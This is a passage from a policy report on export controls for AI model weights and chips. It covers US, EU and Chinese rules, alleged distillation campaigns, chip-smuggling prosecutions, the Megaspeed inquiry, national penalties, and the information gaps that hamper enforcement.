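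### Why published weights escape

Software or technology generally falls outside the EAR if it is published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting weights on a website where anyone can download and share them meets this test.

Many open-weight licences restrict use, for example by forbidding military work. These restrictions do not obviously stop the weights from counting as published, because users can still pass on the file. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers and bars them from sharing copies has not published the weights. Offering the public a chatbot does not publish the weights either, however many people use it.

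The published model stays outside the EAR even if an American later e-mails the same file to a Chinese weapons maker. But the exclusion does not cover unpublished improvements that the sender adds.

EU law has a similar effect, but the legal basis is less certain. The notes to Annex I exempt software and technology in the public domain, meaning made available with no restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. Article 8 has a similar exemption for technical assistance, but Article 4, which covers unlisted items, has none. A government could therefore argue that uploading model weights is an export under Article 4 if the developer knows that a missile programme will use them. It would still have to show that weights available to the whole world are *intended* for that programme, which will be difficult unless the developer arranged the release with the programme.

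It is also uncertain whether the EU exemption covers first publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the American journal *Science* a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the main question. If the EU ever listed model weights, a member state could use the same reasoning to require a licence before their first release.

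An American attempt to restrict the publication of model weights would face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A panel of federal appeal judges held in 1999 that the rules violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000. Another appeal court held that year that the First Amendment protects source code. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because programmers read code to exchange ideas and nobody reads the numbers in a model that way. Still, a developer could argue that researchers study weights and build on them.

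The constitution is one reason open weights are not controlled. BIS also excluded them in 2025 because it thought their benefits outweighed their risks, though it said it would keep watching those risks. It could decide differently about a model that gives anyone who downloads it real help in making a biological weapon. Any control would have to apply before release, because no authority can recall the copies afterwards.

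### Do a model's answers transfer technology?

A customer who queries a model over the internet does not receive its weights. The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on this kind of access, even for models above its threshold. BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from American models while keeping the weights secure.

A model's answer may still contain controlled technology. If a model gave an engineer in Shanghai an unpublished design for a listed chip, controlled technology would arguably have left the United States, even though software wrote the text. The company running the model would be the most likely exporter, though it might not know what the answer contained. Most answers do not raise this problem, because they repeat published information or do not concern listed items. The risk grows as models become able to produce designs that no human has published.

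In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can reproduce some of the strong model's abilities this way without copying any of its weights.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) through millions of requests since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted.

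The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and proxy services called "transfer stations", which hid customers' locations. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some requests aimed to extract the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer.

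The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique and describe the companies' access as a breach of terms of use. A breach of contract is not an export violation. To establish an export violation, BIS would first have to show that the model's answers are technology subject to the EAR. Chains of thought are the best candidate, because they show in detail how the model solves problems and help a competitor develop its own model. Ordinary answers about cooking or French grammar are much weaker candidates. BIS would then have to find a rule that requires a licence, and the list no longer covers even the weights of the model that produced the answers.

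The Entity List could supply that rule for some customers. BIS added Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, to the list in January 2025. But if answers counted as controlled exports to Zhipu, the American laboratory that sent them would be the exporter. It could be liable for supplying a competitor, even though the competitor had hidden behind a proxy. BIS could also pursue the customer for causing the violation, but it would have far more power over the American company it was trying to protect.

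It is also easy to exaggerate how much the answers contain. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so five billion tokens of distilled text would be about 0.03% of that. A small number of examples can still have a large effect late in training, when developers use the best ones, and the advisory argues that distillation cuts both development time and cost. But the agencies' claim that distillation forms the "core" of the companies' AI strategy is hard to reconcile with how much those companies spend on chips and their own training. Axios reported in April 2026 that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

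Export law is a poor tool for this problem. Controlling individual answers would require a provider to classify millions of pieces of text a day. Better checks on bulk accounts and resellers would address the conduct more directly, and governments could penalise companies that use false identities without classifying every answer as technology.

### China's proposed controls

China moved towards listing AI technology in the same autumn that the United States removed model weights from its list. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

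This is close to the distinction BIS made in 2025. A Chinese company could let a customer in Brazil query a restricted model hosted in China, but would need permission to install it on a server in São Paulo. Both governments wanted their companies to sell access while keeping control of the model.

China's draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This wording suggests that a company could need a licence to publish a restricted model for the first time, even though people could then share it freely. American law has no such requirement. The effect depends largely on how simple the licensing is, since a quick filing would hardly slow a release, while a security review could stop it.

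| | US entry 4E091, never enforced | US rules in December 2026 | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a server abroad | Licence above the threshold, with exceptions | Usually no licence | Licence if the model is restricted |
| Online access to a model | No new restriction | Generally not an export | Outside the draft |
| Model already public | Excluded | Generally outside the EAR | Exempt |
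| First open release | Excluded | Generally outside the EAR | Simplified licensing for open-source exports |

The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The licensing system is still a draft, but until a final list takes effect, companies, including Chinese developers, must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

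One reason BIS gave for not controlling weaker closed models was that foreigners could download better open ones. If the proposal led China to hold back its strongest open models, that reason would lose force, and a future American control on weights could keep more models from foreigners.

### The same weights, sent or published

Suppose an American company has an unpublished general-purpose model that analyzes satellite images well. A contractor in Chengdu that writes planning software for the Chinese air force asks for the weights. The company can send the weights privately or publish them.

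| What the company knows about the contractor | Private transfer | Independent public release |
|---|---|---|
| It works for ordinary air-force units | Usually no licence | No licence |
| It will use the model for military intelligence | Licence | No licence for the weights |
| It will use the model to design a nuclear missile | Licence | No licence for the weights |
| It is on the Entity List | Licence | No licence for the weights |

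The military rule for China doesn't cover the weights in the first row, because they are EAR99 and the rule covers only more sensitive items. The company would still have to consider whether the State Department's separate arms rules apply, particularly if its engineers help the contractor fit the model into a weapon. BIS could also stop the transfer with a letter if it learned of the plan in time.

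Publishing the weights removes the licence requirement for them, even where a private transfer would plainly need a licence. But if the contractor pays the company to post the model, and the company knows that the model will serve military intelligence, the contract itself could still count as prohibited support under section 744.6. Tuning the published model for the contractor afterwards could also count.

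A Dutch company with the same model would face different gaps. On the literal reading of the EU's arms-embargo test, a private transfer for conventional air-force planning would not trigger Article 4. If the company knew that the contractor would use the model to design a nuclear-capable missile, it would have to notify the Dutch authority before sending the weights. Publishing the weights would make it harder to prove that they were meant for the missile, but Article 4 does not expressly exempt publication.

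There is a reasonable case for treating a private transfer differently from a public release when the danger is a military advantage. A private transfer gives the contractor something its rivals lack, while a public release also gives the model to the American air force and to people who can look for its weaknesses. This reasoning fails for a model that helps users make a pathogen, because each additional user adds to the danger and defenders may need years to produce a vaccine. The current rules treat both kinds of model the same once their weights are public.

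## How are violations found and punished, and what do the cases show?

If the seller in the Singapore deal ships the 1,000 H100s without the US licence it needs, nobody who profits from the sale has a reason to report it, and the paperwork may look normal. US investigations can start with an inspection of a customer's site, a shipment held at a port or a report from an insider, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a review of recent cases by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

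### From a held shipment to a penalty

American customs officers and BIS agents can hold goods before they leave the United States. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan to Singapore never pass these officers, so BIS has to ask a foreign government to stop the shipment, or ask to see the chips after they arrive.

Once BIS opens an investigation, it often moves fast. It may subpoena records, interview staff, copy their devices and order the company to preserve documents. If it expects another violation soon, it can also bar the company from dealing in American items for 180 days at a time, without first holding a hearing.

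BIS brings civil cases and the Justice Department brings criminal ones, often in parallel. The maximum civil fine for each violation is about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If the H100s cost $30,000 each, the seller in the Singapore deal could owe up to $60 million. A criminal court can impose up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, but only on someone who acted wilfully.

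Large companies usually settle. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over sales to a Chinese institution on the Entity List. In January 2026 a European company settled for $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had passed chip-making items to a blacklisted factory inside China. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chip-making equipment that reached the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea.

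A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) describes an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration" in export-control fines. The departments don't explain how they calculated this, but they probably used a narrower measure than total fines. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 alone, so an eighteen-fold rise in total fines would mean more than $5 billion.

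### Why knowledge is hard to prove

Investigators can show that a listed chip went to China without a licence only if they have its data sheet, the shipping records and BIS's licence files. That evidence can be enough in a civil case, because officials can impose civil export penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

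Most catch-all controls, by contrast, depend on what the seller knows. Selling unlisted software to a Beijing laboratory, for example, breaks the military-intelligence rule only if the seller knows about the intended use. Even in a civil case, BIS has to prove that the seller knew this on the day of the sale, which a shipping record can't show. Violations involving technical assistance are even harder to prove, because a conversation may leave no record.

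In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove a guilty mind for listed items too. Under *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a firearms case that courts also follow in export prosecutions, a person acts wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know the particular rule. An appeals court applied this standard in 2011 in upholding the conviction of John Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor who had shared military drone research with Chinese and Iranian students. Prosecutors did not have to show that Roth knew the research was on the State Department's arms list. A warning he had received from the university's export officer helped their case.

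A defendant can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth, but the Supreme Court's test for this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) is demanding. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A seller that carelessly misses a red flag does not meet this test.

Prosecutors therefore look for behaviour that is hard to explain innocently. In August 2025 they charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, and pointed out that the defendants had formed it 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. Payments came from Chinese companies that were not the customers named on the paperwork, and ALX had failed a BIS check in Singapore. None of these facts alone proves knowledge, but together they make an honest mistake much less likely.

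Lies are the strongest evidence of knowledge, because a person who disguises a shipment evidently knows that something is wrong with it. Smugglers of listed chips are therefore easier to convict than a supplier that ships openly and never asks what its customer's model is for.

### Chip cases of 2025 and 2026

The two departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. An indictment is only an accusation, and the amounts below come from prosecutors.

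| Case | Alleged scale | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of chips | One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors announced charges against others in December |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Nearly $4 million in payments from China | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Supermicro-linked servers, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026; one pleaded guilty in October |
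| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Agents arrested the owner in October 2026 |

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American manufacturer. The defendants are company co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, and contractor Willy Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors say the group used false documents, deceived inspectors and sent servers through other countries.

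Converge Digest describes the $2.5 billion as the value of server purchases tied to the scheme. This is more careful than many news reports, which treat the whole amount as smuggled goods. Fox News reports a narrower allegation that $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government.

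The EarthMade indictment has three counts: conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that the owner, Greg Lui, bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers about who would use them. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million in ten months from two shipping companies in Malaysia. BIS tells suppliers to be suspicious when a freight company is listed as the final user, and banks should be at least as concerned when a freight company pays for the servers.

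Every case in the table concerns listed chips and an alleged lie about their destination. The cases show that the government can enforce the list against people who lie, but they provide little evidence about the purpose test because none depends on what an AI model was for.

### Punishing a foreign firm that broke no law

An American court can do little to a company in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur that has no staff or money in the United States. BIS can instead put the company on the Entity List without showing that it violated anything. A committee of officials from several departments needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

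When BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, for example, it said the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. A Chinese company doesn't break American export law by doing research in China. Zhipu had no hearing before the decision, which it rejected as lacking a factual basis. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote, while adding a company takes only a majority.

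Listing foreign companies is a reasonable way to decide who may buy American technology, since none of them has a right to it. But a listing is poor evidence of what a company did, and it does not prove smuggling. BIS could reduce the confusion by stating whether it believes a company broke a rule or only poses a risk.

### Megaspeed

BIS listed Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, in November 2026, before any public charge against it. The company's assets had risen about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Such growth is a good reason to check where a company's chips are, but any successful new cloud company would also grow this fast.

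The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the suspected offences as false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations.

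On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. The US departments call the visit an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean officials. Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says that was when it first learned of US interest in the company. If so, the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for four months.

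In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence relating to the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. Singapore never investigated her for espionage. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, though none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

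"Insufficient evidence" does not mean that the police established her innocence. The ministry says that Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 brought little help with the company. American officials may have had good reasons not to share evidence from their own criminal cases with Singapore. But they have little reason to complain that Singapore is slow to act if it lacks records that only an American company holds.

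Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had sent restricted chips to China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the company says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A full count could be strong evidence in the company's favour if outsiders can check serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records, but much weaker if the company chooses what they see.

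The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. As of 11 November, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The case also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, stepped down as chief executive, president and board member on 12 November 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). News organisations had reported that the two had a personal relationship and that US officials suspected Alice Huang of passing information to Beijing. Reuters could not verify the espionage claims, and China rejects them.

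The relationship matters to the inquiry mainly because it may have affected Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed or its checks on the company. Before the resignation, Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. The resignation is not evidence that any chip reached China.

### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore does not enforce American chip controls, so a trader who breaks them has not necessarily broken Singaporean export law. But if the trader told an American supplier that the servers would stay in Malaysia, knowing they would not, that lie may be fraud by false representation. Prosecutors have to prove that the trader dishonestly made a false statement, but not that a foreign country required a licence or that the chips were for a weapon.

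Fraud also carries a longer maximum prison sentence, 20 years compared with two for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included this kind of fraud over server purchases.

Fraud law does not cover a trader who tells a willing supplier where the chips are going, because nobody has lied. Fraud cases also depend heavily on the supplier, whose records show what the buyer promised and whether the supplier believed it. A supplier that ignored obvious warnings may not want to hand those records over. If its staff knew the real destination, the defence can argue that the buyer deceived nobody.

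Malaysia can also use its permit rule for AI chips, under which moving the chips out of the country without a permit can be an offence whatever the buyer told the supplier. Singapore could do the same by listing the chips. That would protect its reputation more reliably than fraud cases, but would mean adopting another country's controls, which its government has so far declined to do.

### How many chips get through?

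Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from reported smuggling and assumptions about how much goes unreported.

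In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It found eight-chip servers selling there for roughly $490,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips. The total omits sellers whose contracts the reporters did not see, so it is more likely too low than too high.

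SemiAnalysis's December 2026 estimate is much larger, equivalent to roughly a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips. It covers chips accumulated over several years, while the other two estimates cover one year and one quarter, respectively.

Server prices give a rough estimate of how many chips the criminal cases involve. In one purchase, EarthMade's owner allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, and assuming eight chips per server, the roughly $3 billion in the Gatekeeper, Supermicro and EarthMade cases would buy about 84,000 chips. If the Supermicro share is limited to the $510 million that allegedly went to China within weeks, the total falls to about 28,000. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the SemiAnalysis estimate.

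These comparisons are crude because the estimates count different things and prosecutors announce cases years after the shipments. But unless SemiAnalysis's estimate is at least ten times too high, most smuggled chips have not led to a public prosecution. Nvidia has argued that building data centres from smuggled chips makes little technical or economic sense because it does not support them. The lack of support may make the chips more expensive to use, but buyers who pay $490,000 for a server evidently expect it to work.

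### A small agency

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for the 2026 fiscal year, to about $235 million, and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The servers in the Supermicro indictment are worth more than ten times that budget.

In 2024 BIS had only about 150 criminal investigators for everything it controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2025 it had around a dozen officers abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

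The FBI, customs officers and prosecutors add many more people to the enforcement effort, but they usually get involved after someone has noticed a problem. BIS also has to process the licence applications that its November 2026 rules require, and the time its experts spend on honest cloud companies in places like Singapore leaves less for dishonest ones. Another ten officers in Southeast Asia would cost a few million dollars a year, which is less than the value of many of the shipments they would be looking for.

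### Penalties in the EU

Each of the EU's 27 member states sets its own penalties for violating the dual-use regulation, but Article 25 requires the penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The table gives the main maximum penalties in four countries in 2025 for deliberately exporting a listed item without an authorisation.

| Country | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5 years; up to 15 for serious cases, such as commercial smuggling | Up to €10 million for a company, plus its profits from the offence |
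| Netherlands | 6 years | For a company, about €1 million or up to 10% of annual turnover |
| France | 5 years; more for organised groups | Up to three times the value of the goods |
| Italy | 6 years | Up to €250,000 |

The basic prison terms are similar, but the maximum fines differ widely. For €25 million of H100s, a French court could impose a fine of up to €75 million, while an Italian court could impose at most €250,000, or 1% of the goods' value. Courts can also confiscate goods or profits, which narrows the gap, but a company that treats fines as a business cost still has much less to fear in Italy. Germany also punishes some negligent violations with fines of up to €500,000, so an exporter there can be fined for carelessness without having the knowledge that Article 4 requires.

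A 2024 directive requires member states to set maximum prison terms of at least five years for many serious violations of EU sanctions. They must also be able to fine companies at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million for these offences. The directive covers a trader who sends AI chips to Russia but not one who sends the same chips to China, because the EU restricts chip exports to China through the dual-use regulation, not sanctions. Extending these penalty rules to serious dual-use offences would remove the difference without changing what exporters may sell.

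The Dutch broker in the Singapore deal faces no Dutch penalty on the known facts, but could be prosecuted in the United States for knowingly helping with an unlicensed sale. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the broker would probably not be extradited from the Netherlands, but would run a much greater risk of arrest when travelling to the United States.

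## Who has the information needed to apply these rules, and who shares it?

In the Singapore deal, only the Shanghai laboratory knows for certain what its model is for. The cloud company knows which accounts use the chips, but not who funds the laboratory. The chip seller knows the cloud company's address, and the Dutch broker may know why the buyer is in a hurry. An intelligence agency might know that a missile institute pays the laboratory, but not that anyone is about to sell the laboratory computing power.

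Most sales divide the facts in a similar way.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, direct customers, requests for support | Who buys from resellers or rents the chips |
| Foundry | The chip's layout, the number of wafers, the company that ordered them | Where that company sells the finished chips |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, the delivery address | Where the server goes next |
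| Reseller | The next buyer and the source of the payment | The final use, unless it asks |
| Data-centre operator | Its tenants and how many chips each one uses | Who is behind a tenant, what the model is for |
| Customs service | Declared goods, value and route | The buyer's business, anything sent electronically |
| Licensing office | Applications, end-use statements, past refusals | Sales for which nobody applied |
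| Intelligence agency | Weapons programmes and some of their front companies | Most ordinary commercial orders |

For a listed chip, the data sheet and the destination usually determine whether the seller needs a licence, and almost any party in the table could check both. To apply a catch-all control, someone must connect the item to a user and the user to a dangerous purpose, and different parties usually hold those facts.

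Customs officers have especially little of this information. The international tariff heading for servers, 8471, also covers laptops, so officers may not be able to tell from a declaration that a crate contains AI hardware. The cluster-management software never goes through customs.

A licensing office knows least about the sales that catch-all controls are meant to stop. Exporters have to apply to export a listed item, so the office has a file on each proposed export. For unlisted items, it has a file only if the exporter was worried enough to contact it or someone tipped it off. The office can send an exporter an official letter only about a sale it has heard of.

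Companies also have a reason not to question their customers closely. A reseller that does so may learn something that makes a licence necessary, and lose the sale to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

### When one EU country refuses a sale

Suppose a Shenzhen company orders an unlisted cooling system from a German manufacturer. BAFA discovers that a missile institute will use it and refuses a licence. Germany has to notify the other member states and the European Commission. If the same buyer then orders from an Italian manufacturer that applies for a licence, the Italian authority will find the German notice and must consult BAFA before approving the sale.

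This works only if the Italian manufacturer applies for a licence. It would have to apply to export an H100, so a refused buyer would face the notice in every member state. For the cooling system, it has to apply only if it knows or suspects something, or has received a letter. The Italian authority has the German notice but doesn't know which of thousands of Italian companies the buyer will contact. It can warn the likeliest suppliers, though this may reveal a competitor's lost order.

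A buyer can also avoid triggering the duty to consult by changing its name. The duty covers "essentially identical" transactions, meaning similar items going to the same end user or consignee. An order from a new trading company in Hong Kong that names a false end user does not match the notice, though an alert official might spot the resemblance.

And sometimes there is no notice to find. If the German manufacturer gets suspicious and simply declines the order, no authority has refused anything.

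When member states tell each other about a licence requirement under Article 4, they may withhold details they consider too sensitive. Under Article 5, which covers cyber-surveillance, if all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the Commission publishes this so that exporters can see it. Article 4 has no such procedure. Adding one would help the Italian manufacturer, but it would also warn the buyer.

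The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 487 refusals in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, and 18,549 individual licences granted by member states, about 38 for every refusal. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6 billion. A category combining unlisted and miscellaneous items made up €3.2 billion, so catch-all controls may account for a fair amount of licensed trade.

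Global licences, which let one exporter make repeated sales, often to several countries, covered another €36.5 billion. The Commission cannot break that value down precisely by item or destination, so it has difficulty examining nearly half of the EU's authorised dual-use trade.

### The shared system and Article 23

National authorities exchange refusal notices through the Dual-Use e-System, a secure network that the Commission runs. They can also voluntarily use it to share information about their national control lists. British officials can see refusals for essentially identical deals through a separate tool, because the EU regulation still applies to exports from Northern Ireland.

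Links to customs are less complete. In 2024 only Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and the Belgian region of Wallonia used the Commission's electronic licensing system, which can pass licences directly to customs computers. Finland was testing a link for countries with their own licensing systems.

Article 23 of the regulation provides for a less formal exchange of data between authorities about sensitive end users, suspicious buyers and the routes they use. This is the best chance of catching the renamed Shenzhen company, because an official might recognise its address or its freight agent. But the article does not require a country to pass on any given tip, so a lot depends on whether officials know and trust each other.

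Enforcement officials from the member states met six times in 2024. Reported infringements rose from 192 to 270 in a year, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. The increase could equally be due to better detection or more smuggling.

In June 2026 the European Commission launched an evaluation of the whole regulation, which "should identify shortcomings" in how the system works. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers. Under the regulation, the Commission has until 10 September 2028 to report its main findings, so a change in the law is probably years away.

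The evaluation would be most useful if it measured how often a buyer got something from one member state after another had refused a licence for it. The number of refusals alone can't show whether they kept buyers from getting what they wanted. The Commission could compare old refusal notices with later customs and company records for a sample of buyers.

### What Wassenaar members tell each other

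Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell each other when they refuse exports of listed dual-use items to countries outside the arrangement. They report total refusals twice a year for most items. They report each refusal separately for the more sensitive items, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60.

Each government makes its own decision and need not consult the others first, but if it approves a sensitive sale that another member refused in the past three years, it must tell the others afterwards. The Australia Group, a similar forum for chemical and biological items, asks its members to consult before they approve a sale that another member has refused, which is much more useful to the country that refused.

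Wassenaar members agreed in 2003 to control exports of some unlisted items intended for military use in countries under arms embargoes. The embargo must come from the UN Security Council or from a regional arrangement that the member follows, so the agreement does not clearly cover China. Members regularly report the exports they refuse, but these reports cover items on Wassenaar's lists. A member that stops unlisted software from reaching a Chinese laboratory may tell the others but is not specifically required to.

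Members also have good reason to share little, because Russia still belongs to the arrangement and a report about a suspicious buyer could reach people sympathetic to that buyer. Singapore and Malaysia don't belong, so their customs services, which are the most likely to see a diverted server, don't receive the reports.

### Why officials and companies hold back

An agency that learned about a front company from an intercepted phone call may refuse to share the name, because the company would stop using that phone if it found out. Officials can partly avoid this problem by sending the exporter a letter that gives an instruction without the evidence. They can't easily do the same with a foreign police force, which may need evidence it can use in court. Singapore, for example, complained that it got little American help with Megaspeed.

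Commercial secrecy also limits what can be shared. Nvidia's customer list would be valuable to its competitors. American law keeps what companies tell BIS in licence applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. BIS could therefore give Malaysia the list of chip importers it wants, but a senior official would have to approve it. Sharing only serial numbers and delivery addresses would give Malaysian customs officers most of what they need without revealing prices or future orders.

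Data-protection law is a smaller obstacle to sharing this information than companies sometimes suggest. EU rules protect information about people, not company names, so a data-centre operator in Rotterdam can usually disclose that a Shanghai company is its tenant. But the logins and messages of the tenant's staff are personal data, and a demand from an American agency does not by itself justify sending them abroad.

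China restricts information more directly. Its 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. American officials also need the Chinese commerce ministry's consent to visit a company in China and check that it is using a product as promised. The two governments agreed on a procedure for these end-use checks in 2004, but China can delay or refuse a visit.

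In October 2022 BIS said that if a government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would start putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List. Visits resumed, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after checking them. The threat evidently worked, but a visit arranged weeks ahead gives a dishonest company time to hide evidence of violations, and a visitor can count servers without learning who logs in to them.

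The United States has therefore tried to make companies, and possibly the chips themselves, supply more of the information.

### Checks on remote users

The January 2026 policy for H200-class chips going to China requires a list of remote users. The buyer must also describe how it checks its customers and physically protects the chips. If it rents them out, it must prevent military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List from logging in or using any model trained on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also restricts the transfer of trained model weights to users the applicant has not disclosed.

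Officials thus learn the intended users' names before the chips leave the United States, which is rare in export control. But a customer who signs up a year later will not be on the original list, and a customer who rents through a front company may never be listed if that company is in a country other than the eight the rule names.

The main objection is that the policy relies on Chinese cloud companies to keep out the Chinese military. A manager in Shenzhen would take a serious personal risk by turning away an army unit and telling an American agency why. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it still needs the Chinese government's consent to inspect the site.

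BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. If that estimate is roughly right, the checks will be very superficial.

The same questions would be more useful in Singapore or Malaysia, where an operator can answer honestly without reporting on its own country's military. The November 2026 rule moves toward this approach by requiring ownership checks, which foundries must also carry out.

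### Checks by chip foundries

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for Huawei. It had apparently made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such pieces.

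TSMC had the design file throughout. It had manufactured the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until American rules stopped it in 2020, so its engineers may have been better placed than any government to notice a resemblance to that chip. But a foundry has little reason to look closely at an order when the customer is paying and is not on any restricted-party list.

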